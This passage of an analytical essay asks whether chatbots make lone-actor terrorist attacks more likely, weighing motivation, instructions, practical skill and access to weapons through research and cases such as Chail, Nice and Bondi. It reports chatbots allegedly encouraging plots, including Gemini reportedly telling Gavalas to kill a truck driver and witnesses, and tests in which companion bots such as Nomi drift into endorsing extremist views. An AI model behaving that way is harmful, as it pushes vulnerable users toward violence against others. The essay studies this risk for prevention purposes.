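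The same conversations may have ended the attempt. Chail told police two months later that, while hiding in the castle grounds, he had remembered the chatbot's message that his purpose was to live and had decided not to kill anyone. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. If so, Chail lost his resolve at the final stage of the plot, although the officer had already seen him and might have stopped him anyway. Chail was a patient in a secure hospital when he gave this explanation, and he had an obvious interest in presenting himself well. His account is still the most direct evidence from a real plot that a chatbot's message helped to stop an attack.

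Chail had the intention and the weapon before he had the app, but some commentators give the chatbot a larger role than that order of events allows. An opinion piece in The New Republic cites him to argue that chatbots can push people towards radicalisation in the first place. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) calls his the only confirmed case of a chatbot aiding someone's self-radicalisation towards political violence. "Aiding" is defensible if it means keeping an existing intention alive. In the multiplication model, the chatbot may have first raised and then lowered his persistence, but it did not add him to N.

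### The Gavalas lawsuit

In a lawsuit against Google, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleges that the company's chatbot Gemini gave him the intention to attack. In 2025, Gavalas came to believe that Gemini was conscious and was his wife. According to the complaint, as described by Peter Beck of the news site Court Watch, Gemini fed his belief in a government conspiracy and sent him to the cargo area of Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a robot. Gemini allegedly told him to destroy the truck and kill the driver and any witnesses. He went there with knives, but no truck came. Gemini then allegedly called off the mission, and he drove home. He died by suicide three days later, on 2 October 2025.

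Google contests the claim. According to The New Republic, the company has described the conversations as part of a long role-play. In its motion to dismiss, Google wrote that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis line several times, including in one of their last exchanges. It also wrote that Gemini once tried to end a conversation for his safety, and that he replied that it had misinterpreted him. The judge had not ruled on the motion when Beck wrote.

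If the allegations are true, they describe a different danger from the one in Chail's case. A chatbot that draws someone into violence he had not been considering adds him to N instead of strengthening his persistence. The same delusion also made the plan fail at the target for lack of opportunity, because the truck existed only in the story. Even complete transcripts could not show what Gavalas would have done without the chatbot.

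### Tests of longer conversations

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested how ten chatbots respond to users drifting towards extremism. Six were mainstream and general-purpose, including ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three were companion chatbots (Replika, Nomi and Character.ai). The tenth was Arya, which belongs to Gab, a social network with a far-right following.

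Two analysts posed as users interested in antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant ideas. On each theme they played a curious newcomer, a convinced believer and a believer who wanted to act. Each conversation began with two standard prompts, followed by eight that depended on the replies. Each analyst tested every combination of theme and role on ten systems, which produced 180 conversations and 1,800 responses in total. Both analysts scored the responses from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

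About half of the responses pushed back against the user, 19 percent affirmed his views without challenge, and 9 percent actively encouraged them. Arya was by far the worst, with 162 of its 180 responses scoring 4 or more. The other nine systems produced 54 such responses out of 1,620, or one in 30. Companions produced 33 of those 54, about 6 percent of their responses, compared with 2 percent for the mainstream general-purpose systems.

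Excluding Arya, the average score rose from 1.6 for the first response in a conversation to 2.1 for the tenth. The table covers the systems for which Dukić and colleagues report the change.

| System | Type | Average risk score | Change from first to tenth response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | +1.5 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General-purpose | 1.8 | +0.3 |
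| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 1.4 | +0.5 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 1.4 | +0.3 |
| Grok | General-purpose | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0.0 |

In some conversations, Nomi rejected extremist claims at first but had adopted them by the tenth reply. The mainstream systems were no more careful with users who wanted to act, averaging 1.7 for that role, compared with 1.8 for the newcomer and 1.6 for the believer.

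Dukić and colleagues read the rise as a sign that safeguards may weaken over time. But they asked the analysts to press harder wherever a chatbot showed weakness, so the rise may instead reflect tougher prompts. The gap between companions and other systems may also reflect the study's design, because the researchers gave the companions personalities that were "judgement-free", edgy and loyal, which would make agreement more likely. Ten exchanges is also short for a relationship. Chail and his chatbot sent each other more than 5,000 messages, according to The New Republic.

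The higher-risk responses mostly endorsed conspiracy theories and seldom incited violence directly. In McCauley and Moskalenko's terms, these responses would move a person up the pyramid of opinion, but most people high on that pyramid never act, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks than about beliefs. The tests also could not show a change in anyone's beliefs, because the users were analysts playing a part.

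### Whether a chatbot can hold someone back

The same tests give some support to the opposite possibility. Claude was the only system that consistently de-escalated. In one conversation it recognised where the user's reasoning was heading, suggested constructive things to do and encouraged him to talk to people he trusted. Dukić and colleagues propose studying whether chatbots could help with prevention under human supervision. But the same limitation applies here, because a calming reply to an analyst does not show that an angry person would calm down.

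There is little evidence from real users beyond the two court cases. Chail said that a reply from two weeks earlier made him turn back. Google says Gavalas received several referrals to a crisis line, but he still died. His death alone cannot show how often referrals work, because conversations that end well don't lead to lawsuits.

A chatbot might also prevent some attacks just by delaying them. In the invented figures above, one in five people gives up each month, so a conversation that postponed an attack by a month would sometimes prevent it, even if the conversation changed nobody's mind. But people could equally use the time to prepare, and none of these sources measures which happens. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) adds that what a person believes the public thinks can encourage or discourage violence. A lonely user might take a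 chatbot's approval or objection as a sign of what other people think, though this is conjecture.

The effect depends heavily on which chatbot a person uses. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has warned that terrorists could build chatbots to radicalise people. Allen found little evidence that such chatbots exist yet, and noted that for now a user would have to look for them. Someone who has made up his mind may do that, or choose a chatbot like Arya whose answers already match his views, so the average behaviour of mainstream chatbots is a poor guide to what he will hear. An undecided person is more likely to be using a mainstream chatbot for everyday reasons, and may encounter an objection he did not ask for.

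## Instructions and practical skill

Someone who stays committed to an attack still has to know what his method requires and be able to do it. These are separate conditions in the multiplication model because a person can know what to do without being able to do it. Many people, for instance, could read a clear account of how to land a small plane and still crash on their first attempt. A chatbot can supply instructions directly, but it can improve a user's skill only if he practices. How much its advice helps a would-be attacker therefore depends partly on whether he lacks instructions or skill.

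### Technique and practical judgement

In *Beyond the Internet*, the political scientist Michael Kenney (2010) uses two Greek words to distinguish kinds of knowledge. Techne is abstract technical knowledge, which an author can set out in explicit steps and which is the same everywhere. Mētis is practical know-how, which people acquire by doing and which varies from place to place. Kenney argues that the internet spreads techne well and mētis badly, and that this probably helps explain why al-Qaeda and similar groups had used it so little for training.

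His argument draws on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed militants and dozens of police and intelligence officers. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he contrasts two British plots. The men behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 included a doctor, but they lacked the skills of the petty criminals who had bombed London's transport network two years earlier, killing 52 people. The comparison suggests that general education is a poor substitute for training. It is weaker evidence about the value of practice, because two of the four 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, which gave them better instruction as well as more experience.

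Much of what Kenney calls mētis is ordinary local knowledge. Al-Qaeda first wanted two veteran fighters to be pilots in the September 11, 2001 attacks, but they struggled to rent an apartment in California, let alone learn English and complete flight training. Men who had lived in Germany for years replaced them. A lone attacker who strikes near his home already has this local knowledge. He is more likely to lack experience with weapons. Kenney notes that skill comes from practice, which also gives neighbours and police something to notice. In the multiplication model, the attacker can therefore raise P(skill) only by lowering P(undetected).

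Many lone attackers seem to practise little. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) covers 55 of them in Europe and North America. Sixty-two percent chose firearms and 44 percent tried to make explosives. Yet only 15 percent had a military or paramilitary background, 35 percent took firearms training and 33 percent practised shooting by themselves. The training and practice figures are minimums because information was missing in about three cases in ten.

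Schuurman and colleagues suggest that limited expertise may explain why lone attackers kill fewer people than groups do. The evidence for this is mixed, because the European and American data on training point in different directions.

### The internet as a training camp

In *The Internet* (2008), Anne Stenersen, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, asked whether websites could replace the camps where al-Qaeda had trained its recruits. She distinguished between using the internet as a library and using it as a classroom. The library was huge, and one collection alone held some 300 Arabic documents, or about 10,000 pages. But sympathisers who lacked the experience to check the material had compiled much of it. Some of it was wrong, and there was so much that a beginner could hardly tell the good from the bad.

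On one of the largest jihadist forums, the training section held fewer than 4 percent of about 19,000 discussion threads, and the self-appointed experts answering questions there seemed to have little or no practical experience. Stenersen concluded that the internet was a "resource bank" and at most a "pre-school" for real training. Petter Nesser, looking at European cells in the same period, found only one that might have developed its abilities entirely online. Even Abu Musab al-Suri, a strategist who urged Muslims to train at home with material from the internet, thought the most dangerous work needed an experienced supervisor.

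In 2011 a forum ran an explosives course for beginners, with a tutor who set homework and answered questions, which was closer to having an AI advisor. Stenersen's *‘Bomb-making for Beginners’* (2013) follows the course from inside the forum. The thread drew more than 19,000 views, but only 58 members posted in it, nine of them regularly, and six took the test at the end of the first part. After two weeks the main instructor lost his internet access for unexplained reasons. His assistant taught alone until he also disappeared, and the teaching stopped a month after it began.

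Nobody knows whether any of the six learned to do anything. Stenersen could not see private messages or find out who the participants were, and some may only have been curious. She thought such a course mattered mainly because it helped people who did not know where to start and lacked the patience for research. A determined person could find the technical content elsewhere. The course's main weakness was that it depended on one or two instructors. A chatbot does not, which is the clearest reason to doubt that the poor record of online training will continue.

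The same article describes three men in Ohio who in 2004 and 2005 wanted to prepare to fight American forces in Iraq. They downloaded training videos and manuals, but they also sought training from a former soldier, who was working undercover for the FBI. The men had plenty of instructions but could not judge them. One hoped to train recruits with a video that Stenersen considers too advanced for any beginner.

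In a later paper, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, Stenersen reports that online material has become better at teaching, which helps lone actors in particular. Self-study remains the usual method. She calls online interaction a potentially powerful tool that jihadists have not fully exploited, but notes that researchers know little about what happens on encrypted apps.

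### Who learned online

The best-known figures on online learning come from Britain. Gill, Corner and colleagues (2017), in *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, used press reports and court documents to study 223 people, excluding Irish republicans, whom British courts had convicted of terrorist offences since 1990 or who had died carrying out an attack. They found evidence that 54 percent had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, rising to 76 percent from 2012 onwards. These figures too are minimums, because the researchers counted missing information as a "no".

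People planning more difficult attacks were more likely to have learned online. The table shows the odds ratios that Gill and colleagues report.

| Feature | Odds ratio for learning online |
|---|---|
| Government target rather than civilians | 4.50 |
| Face-to-face contact with a wider network | 4.39 |
| Extreme right rather than jihadist | 3.39 |
| Bombing rather than another kind of attack | 3.34 |
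| Lone actor rather than cell member | 2.64 |

Those who chose arson or unarmed assault were significantly less likely to have learned online. Gill and colleagues argue that this is because people look up what they cannot already do or get from companions.

Because these are odds ratios, the differences in probability are smaller. Eighty-three percent of those who plotted against government targets had learned online. An odds ratio of 4.50 implies about 52 percent for those who chose civilians, so those who chose government targets were about 1.6 times as likely to have learned online.

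Two of the comparisons are shaky. The article contradicts itself about lone actors. Its results and discussion describe them as more likely than cell members to learn online, but its abstract lists acting within a cell among the features associated with online learning. The version in the results and discussion fits the explanation by need, but only about 17 percent of the sample acted outside a cell, so the estimate rests on fewer than 40 people. Gill and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of 119 lone actors in which the ideological gap was reversed. In that study, 65 percent of those inspired by al-Qaeda had learned online, compared with 37 percent of those on the extreme right.

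Online learning mostly accompanied personal contact instead of replacing it. Among people who plotted an attack, those who had attended training camps were more likely to have also learned online. Only one person in ten used the internet to get past a particular obstacle in planning an attack. That figure could be low because few plotters meet such obstacles or because static web pages seldom help with them. An interactive advisor should differ most from a website when a plotter meets such an obstacle.

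*Identifying distinct types of internet use that predict the likelihood of planning* (Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, 2025) separates practical research from other kinds of internet use, based on official risk assessments of 377 people convicted in England and Wales. Of the 33 people who had used the internet mainly to look up targets or methods, without posting propaganda or contacting fellow extremists, 86 percent had planned or committed an attack. The figure was 30 percent for people who had only read about ideology and 21 percent for those who posted or made contact.

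The 86 percent is based on about 28 people. It leaves out 48 others who also looked up tactical information, because Schumann and colleagues placed them in the third group for being active online. The share of attackers among everyone who sought tactical information could be from 35 to 94 percent, depending on how many of those 48 were attackers. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a person who has already decided to attack has a reason to look up how. The outcome combines 31 completed attacks with 78 that the authorities intercepted, so it measures involvement in a plot rather than whether attacks succeeded.

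Together, the British studies suggest that plotters who want instructions usually find some. The studies don't show that the instructions were adequate or that the plotters could follow them.

### Times Square, Parsons Green and Boston

Two well-known bombings show that training does not guarantee success. Faisal Shahzad, an American citizen who had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, left a car bomb in Times Square in New York on 1 May 2010. It did not explode, and nobody was hurt. On 15 September 2017, 18-year-old Ahmed Hassan left a bomb on a London Underground train that reached Parsons Green station. It did not work as he intended, but it injured dozens of people, none of whom died. Hassan had told immigration officials that Islamic State trained him to kill, but he said at his trial that he had made this up, so his training is less certain than Shahzad's.

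Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, brothers with no known formal training, bombed the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, killing three people and injuring more than 260. Prosecutors suggested in a 2014 court filing that the brothers would have had difficulty succeeding without training or help. However, nobody was ever charged with helping them build the bombs, and the accepted account is that they worked from published instructions.

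All three plots reached their targets. A lack of practical skill then prevented or reduced the harm in New York and London, but not in Boston. Training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, at least for attacks of this kind. Three famous cases can't show how often untrained people succeed, because those who give up or fail at home rarely become famous. Shahzad's instructors were in Pakistan while he prepared his attack in the United States, whereas a chatbot can be available throughout the preparation.

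### Aum Shinrikyo

The case of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that money and expert knowledge are not enough to kill on an enormous scale. This Japanese religious movement had thousands of members, great wealth, its own buildings and a staff that included trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war, and the group sought chemical and biological weapons capable of mass killing. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its chemical attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 injured thousands and killed just over 20 people, a tiny fraction of the number the group had hoped to kill.

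One explanation is tacit knowledge. A degree in a related subject does not give a scientist hands-on experience of a particular task, and Aum's members could not get that experience from books. Another explanation is organisation. Aum worked in secret and in haste under a leader whom followers could hardly contradict, which made mistakes harder to discover. Brian Jackson, who led a RAND Corporation team that studied how terrorist groups learn, stresses that to gain new abilities, groups must learn from experience and store the lessons in routines that guide what they do next.

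An AI advisor that knew more than Aum's scientists might have made a difference if the group mainly lacked knowledge, but it would have helped less if the trouble was organisation. A lone actor avoids the quarrels and deference of a group, but he also has nobody to share or check the work. A chatbot that kept track of earlier conversations could provide some of the memory that Jackson attributes to groups, though not the extra workers.

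Aum is a fair comparison only for the most ambitious plots, because it chose some of the hardest weapons to make. We can learn almost nothing from its failures about attacks with a knife or a car, which need little preparation.

### How an advisor differs from a manual

A manual is the same for every reader. Its author has to guess what readers know and never learns where they went wrong. No set of instructions can be complete, so readers have to fill the gaps themselves. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper about work in general, points out that people usually need some tacit knowledge just to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real conditions.

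An interactive advisor can fill some of these gaps for a lone attacker. It can explain unfamiliar terms, adjust its answers to what he already knows, divide a large task into smaller ones and respond when he reports a problem. It can answer basic questions repeatedly and remain available, unlike the tutors of 2011, who vanished after a month. According to Breaking Defense (2026), one study found that the Nigerian group Boko Haram used AI for "weapons troubleshooting", among other purposes, which is help that a manual cannot give. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) raises the possibility that chatbots could guide attacks without a human instructor.

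Simple arithmetic shows when such help would matter. If a task has n steps and a person gets each one right with probability r, independently of the others, he completes the whole task with probability rⁿ. In this table, which uses invented numbers, a novice gets each step right 90 percent of the time, good advice halves his errors, and bad advice increases them by half.

| Number of steps | No advice (90% per step) | Good advice (95%) | Bad advice (85%) |
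|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 44% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 20% |

Advice hardly changes the outcome of a one-step task, but over ten steps good advice raises the chance of success by about 70 percent and bad advice cuts it by more than 40 percent. This calculation assumes that a single error makes the whole task fail. A person who can notice errors and try again needs the advice less.

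Even a very good chatbot can't demonstrate a movement or take over when the user struggles, as an instructor in the same room can. It also has only the information the user types or shows it, and a novice often leaves out an important detail because he doesn't know it matters. Photographs and video help, but they show only what he thought to point the camera at, and they don't convey how something feels to the touch.

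The third problem is that a beginner has little to check an answer against, so he may miss a mistake that an expert might spot. He is in the same position as the Ohio men, except that a chatbot's answer may look more convincing than a forum post because it fits his question more closely. He could ask a second chatbot, but if the two disagree, he has little way to tell which is right.

### Whether skill will remain a limit

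The best argument that skill will remain a limit is that people with more help than a chatbot can give still failed. Shahzad trained at a camp, where instructors can watch a student and correct his hands, but he still failed. Aum's scientists could work side by side and try again after a failure, but they still fell far short. Text on a screen should help a person working alone even less. He would still need practice, which takes time, and in that time he might be discovered or lose his resolve. The people who depend most on an advisor would also tend to be the least able to describe a problem or recognise a mistake.

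The Boston attackers, however, needed no instructor, and Breivik also taught himself. When a method is within reach of an ordinary person, an AI advisor only has to help more novices reach a fairly low level of skill, and it can tutor any number of them at once. Kenney's and Stenersen's early evidence is about static files and unreliable volunteers, so it is of little use for judging the effect of a patient tutor with expert knowledge.

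Tacit knowledge may also be easier to put into words than Kenney supposed. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a paper unrelated to violence, reports that language models can infer unspoken rules from experts' behaviour and help pass them on to novices. However, the method needs examples of expert behaviour, and a decision rule is easier to put into words than a manual skill. Laboratory trials that compare novices with and without AI help are a more direct test.

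The two arguments apply to different attacks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lack of skill limits elaborate plots much more than simple ones, and most lone attackers already choose simple methods. Better advice can't add much for them because they already have nearly all the skill they need. An advisor that did improve skill would mainly help people attempt more complicated attacks, so it would be more likely to make some attacks more harmful than to multiply their number. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington research organisation CSIS, also predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, including lone-actor violence, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism.

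Advice could also affect a plot without teaching the plotter anything. Schuurman and colleagues argue that most people can't sustain the drive to attack unless they believe they are capable of it. A chatbot that made a difficult plan sound manageable could therefore keep someone going who would otherwise have given up. It could also persuade a plotter to abandon a simple attack he could carry out for a more ambitious one that was beyond his ability.

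## Weapons, materials and access to targets

A plotter who is determined, well informed and competent still needs a weapon and a target without effective protection. In the multiplication model, this is the fourth condition, opportunity. It depends on objects, places and other people, so an advisor that supplies only words should have less influence over it than over instructions.

### Routine activity theory

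The sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979 to explain why burglary and theft in the United States had risen sharply while poverty had fallen. They pointed out that more people spent the day away from home, and that their empty houses held more goods that were valuable and easy to carry. Crime could therefore rise even if no more people wanted to commit it.

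In their theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target come together without a capable guardian present. The guardian may be a police officer or a neighbour who happens to be at home. Persistence in the multiplication model roughly matches the motivated offender, and opportunity covers the other two elements. The original theory does not treat weapons separately. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, who applied similar ideas to terrorism in 2006, divided opportunity into targets, weapons, everyday tools such as cars and phones, and social conditions that make attacks easier.

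LaFree's *Explaining Successful Terrorist Attacks* tested the theory on a dataset of failed and successful plots. It fitted separate logistic regressions for variables about the offender, the target and guardians, then a fourth with all of them. Each group of variables was significantly associated with success, and the combined model predicted best. This is modest support for the theory, since adding relevant variables usually improves a model. The dataset also covers only people who were already plotting, so it can't show how many others never found an opportunity.

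Researchers know less about how lone attackers choose their targets. Becker (2014), in *Explaining Lone Wolf Target Selection in the United States*, noted that few analyses had considered the question and fewer had looked for causes. In the PIRUS-Plots regression, soft targets were associated with about three times the odds of using a weapon, which suggests that the choice of target matters.

### Why simple means reduce the value of advice

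Lone attackers in Europe now rely mostly on simple, accessible means, as Europol's figures for 2025 showed. Australia had a similar pattern before the Bondi attack. Jihadists carried out 11 attacks there between 2014 and 2024, mostly stabbings, and killed seven people.

Simple means appeal to someone working alone because he may already own what he needs or use it every day, and he doesn't have to wait for a delivery or learn a new skill. He also has little to ask an expert, because he already has the skills involved, such as driving.

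The overall value of advice therefore depends on which methods plotters choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of plotters who choose a simple method have the knowledge and skill to use it, compared with 30 percent of those who choose an elaborate one. If 80 percent of plotters choose simple methods, 82 percent of all plotters are already competent, and perfect advice could increase the number of attacks by at most 22 percent. If only 20 percent choose simple methods, 43 percent are competent, and perfect advice could more than double the number.

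This calculation counts attacks but leaves out the harm they cause. It also assumes that advice doesn't change a plotter's choice of method, but with a patient tutor he might attempt one he would otherwise have thought too difficult.

### Cronin on which technologies violent actors adopt

Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism, has studied which new technologies violent groups and individuals took up over roughly the past 150 years. Her *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, governments and scientific elites can restrict a technology because it is expensive, difficult to develop and secret, as nuclear weapons were. In an open one, the technology spreads through ordinary commerce to professionals, hobbyists and consumers. Her main historical example is dynamite, a commercial product that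 contributed to the first wave of modern terrorism in the late nineteenth century. She thinks today's digital technologies are more like dynamite than nuclear weapons.

Cronin's lethal empowerment theory, as Broekaert and Clarke summarise it in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, holds that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are accessible, fairly cheap, portable, concealable, simple to use and sold off the shelf. These technologies also tend to belong to a cluster of new inventions that reinforce one another. According to the theory, an ordinary product that thousands of people can use is more likely to spread among attackers than a superior weapon that only a specialist can operate.

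A chatbot fits most of this description, since it is cheap, commercially available and easy to use. But the theory is about which technologies people adopt, and adoption doesn't show that a technology makes them more dangerous. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, a study of how violent groups adopt consumer technology, found that early adopters disproportionately underperform or fail. Companies then improve the product for their ordinary customers, and violent users benefit too. If chatbots follow this pattern, poor early results won't reliably predict later ones.

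In the abstract of *Power to the People*, Cronin argues that new technology has given ordinary people access to means of mass violence that states once monopolised, and that states are failing to limit its spread. Yet she acknowledges in her essay that most attacks still use familiar weapons or low-tech ones such as vehicles and knives. Broekaert and Clarke are more cautious about AI. They expect it to make the worst possible cases more severe, but to make likelier uses, such as propaganda and operational planning, only moderately worse.

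### Nice, New Orleans and Bondi

Three of the deadliest recent attacks by individuals or pairs depended more on access than on technical knowledge. On 14 July 2016, Mohamed Lahouaiej Bouhlel drove a 19-ton truck into a holiday crowd on the seafront in Nice, killing 86 people, more than Breivik killed after years of preparation. He had rented the truck, according to an EBSCO reference article, and he already worked as a delivery driver.

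Police were present in Nice and shot Bouhlel dead at the scene. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the state set the number of police officers, and the city, as organiser, was responsible for its own measures on the roads. Bouhlel drove alone but had some help beforehand. DW's *All defendants convicted in Nice truck attack terror trial* (2022) reports that a French court convicted eight people of crimes connected with the attack, and some of them had helped him obtain weapons or the truck.

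In New Orleans on 1 January 2025, Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove a rented pickup truck into people celebrating the New Year in the French Quarter, killing 14. The FBI said he had acted alone and was inspired by Islamic State. Officers already on duty in the area killed him in an exchange of fire. Broekaert and Clarke use the attack to illustrate Cronin's theory, because Jabbar relied on a rental service and other consumer technology.

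On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. Police shot and killed one of them, 50-year-old Sajid Akram. According to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026), prosecutors have charged his son Naveed with terrorism and 15 murders. A court has yet to decide his case.

Sajid Akram legally owned six firearms, and the attackers used some of them, according to Murray's report from the official inquiry, *Risky gaps in guns registry noted years before Bondi*. The Nightly reports in *Top NSW police officer criticises federal security agencies over terror intelligence* that his licence dated from 2023.

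The inquiry, a royal commission (an independent investigation with wide legal powers), published interim findings in April 2026. According to SSAA, an Australian sport shooters' association, the commission found that no agency had suggested the law prevented it from taking action that might have stopped the attack. The headline of InDaily Queensland's *No action could stop Bondi shooting* (2026) is a much stronger claim. The finding concerns the legal powers of police and intelligence agencies. Gun law was still relevant, since it allowed Sajid Akram to own the weapons.

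The commission has not yet decided whether protection at the event was adequate. JTA's *Police denied Jewish community’s request for more security before Sydney massacre* (2026) reports that a Jewish security organisation asked for officers at the city's Hanukkah events, but police offered passing patrols instead. City Hub's *Interim Bondi Royal Commission Report Finds Police Monitoring Hanukah Event Told Not* quotes the commission as saying it could not reach a conclusion about police resources from documents alone. SBS News' *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned* (2026) says the final report has been delayed.

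In New Orleans and, according to police, at Bondi, the attackers also brought home-made explosives, which did not go off. A rented truck and legally owned guns caused all the deaths. This may mean that access matters more than knowledge, because the attackers succeeded with ordinary means and failed with the explosives, which required technical skill. But the failures also show that some attackers want more skill than they have, and if an advisor could provide it, attacks like these might kill more people.

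These cases can't show how often simple means lead to mass killing, because researchers and journalists remember them for their death tolls. Most plots in the European database of lone actors, pairs and trios killed nobody. The choice of target also mattered, because in all three cases the attackers struck a dense crowd at a public celebration, and the same weapon would probably have killed far fewer people on a quiet street.

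### How controls limit attackers

Firearms laws determine who may own a gun, which types and how many. They can stop a plotter from getting a gun, leave him with a less deadly one, or delay him long enough to lose his resolve. In Australia, several aspiring attackers struggled to find a gun, which often allowed counterterrorism officers to infiltrate the plot. Weapon controls can therefore lower P(undetected) as well as P(opportunity).

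After the Bondi attack, New South Wales limited how many guns most owners may hold. NSW Police Force's *Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2025* explains further changes, including shorter licence terms and a requirement that owners show at each renewal that they still have a genuine reason for having guns. Police must also refuse a permit to buy a gun if they know that the applicant, or someone who lives with the applicant, has been the subject of a terrorism investigation. Naveed Akram had been investigated and was living with his father, Sajid, at the time of the attack, according to Murray. The rule might well have stopped Sajid Akram from buying his guns if it had been in force at the time.

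The political response has been slower outside New South Wales. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026) urged governments to agree on consistent firearms rules and pay owners to surrender guns in a national buyback. The Australian Government (2026) accepted both recommendations and has given states access to federal intelligence for licensing decisions. The Straits Times reports that the national buyback has stalled over who should pay for it, although New South Wales scheduled its own for November. SSAA objects that the focus on firearms distracts from the causes of violence and from sharing information about dangerous people, but governments can address all of these, and licensing checks are one practical use for shared information.

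The European Union restricts public access to some explosive precursors, which are ordinary chemicals that someone could misuse to make explosives, and requires businesses to report suspicious transactions. The restrictions make the chemicals harder to get, and the reports help the authorities find people who are looking for them. The effect of these controls is hard to measure because a person who gives up at this stage usually leaves no record.

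At the target itself, barriers can keep a vehicle away from a crowd, and guards can stop an attack or end it sooner. Among 94 jihadist-inspired incidents in the United States between 1990 and 2018 that got beyond planning, 12 percent of those against unprotected targets were unsuccessful. Where the target had both armed officers and physical or electronic security, more than 80 percent were unsuccessful.

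Some of that difference may be because people who choose guarded targets have more ambitious plans, which would often fail anywhere. The comparison also leaves out people the protection deterred, so it could understate the benefit at that site and can't show whether those people attacked elsewhere.

### Whether attackers switch to other means

The standard objection to such controls is that a determined attacker will find another weapon or target. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found some evidence for this in 1993. After American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Stronger protection for American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of officials elsewhere increased. Organised groups carried out many of these incidents, so the results may not apply to people acting alone.

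Even when attackers do switch, a control can still reduce harm. Let s be the share of blocked plotters who switch to another method instead of giving up. If the original attack would have killed an average of D people and the replacement kills an average of d, then

deaths after the control ÷ deaths before it = s × d/D

If 60 percent of blocked plotters switch to a replacement that is a fifth as deadly, deaths fall by 88 percent. If all of them switch, deaths still fall by 80 percent. When every blocked plotter switches, the control fails to save lives only if the replacement is at least as deadly as the original.

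Australia's record fits the hopeful version of this calculation. None of the 11 jihadist attacks before Bondi killed more than two people, and only three involved firearms. At Bondi, two men with several legal guns killed more than twice as many people as those 11 attacks combined. The comparison is weak evidence for gun control, because Bondi is a single event, it involved two attackers and a crowd, and police had disrupted the most ambitious earlier plots.

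The record for mass shootings of all kinds is longer. Australia tightened its gun laws in 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people in Tasmania. Simon Chapman and colleagues later counted 13 shootings with at least five deaths between 1979 and the change in the laws, and none from then until May 2016. Suicides and homicides without guns also fell, whereas they would have risen if many people had switched to other methods. But these deaths had been rising before 1996, while gun deaths were already falling, so the trend in deaths without guns changed more. Chapman and colleagues therefore could not say whether the laws had caused gun deaths to fall faster.

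The truck attack in Nice shows that a substitute for a gun isn't always less deadly. Someone who can't get a gun may still be able to rent a truck, and governments can't license trucks as strictly as guns without obstructing much ordinary business. It is therefore useful to protect crowds as well as control weapons.

### What advice can and cannot change

A chatbot cannot hand anyone a weapon, issue a licence or move a barrier. A human accomplice can sometimes do more, as in the 2017 plot against an aircraft leaving Sydney, when a planner abroad arranged to have materials sent to the plotters.

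Advice can shorten the search for information, but it helps only plotters who lack information. Most of the violent plotters in PIRUS-Plots had already acquired a weapon. For many of the others, the obstacle may have been the law, a lack of money or an early arrest, and finding information faster would not remove any of these.

Advice could also affect switching, which would be more worrying. A person who fails to get one weapon may give up, and a chatbot that encouraged him to consider alternatives would raise s. In the example above, raising s from 60 to 80 percent increases deaths by a third, although the control still prevents most of the deaths that would occur without it. However, the most common alternatives are so familiar that few people need anyone to suggest them. Encouragement would probably matter more than information at that point, so part of the chatbot's effect would be on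 the person's persistence.

### Home-made weapons as a policy problem

Home manufacture weakens the distinction between information and material. Firearms law mostly controls finished guns and important parts as they pass through makers, dealers and licensed owners. If someone can turn a design file into a part at home, there may be no sale at which to run a check. Cronin includes 3-D printing among the technologies giving ordinary people access to more powerful weapons.

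Making a printed gun takes more than a design file. Broekaert and Clarke use printed guns as an example of a technology that requires tacit knowledge as well as written instructions. Home production takes time and practice, and a person who can buy a gun legally or who plans to use a vehicle doesn't need to make one. Home production should matter most in countries with strict gun laws, where the alternative to a home-made weapon is often a knife. An advisor that made it easier would weaken the controls that seem to have kept death tolls low there.

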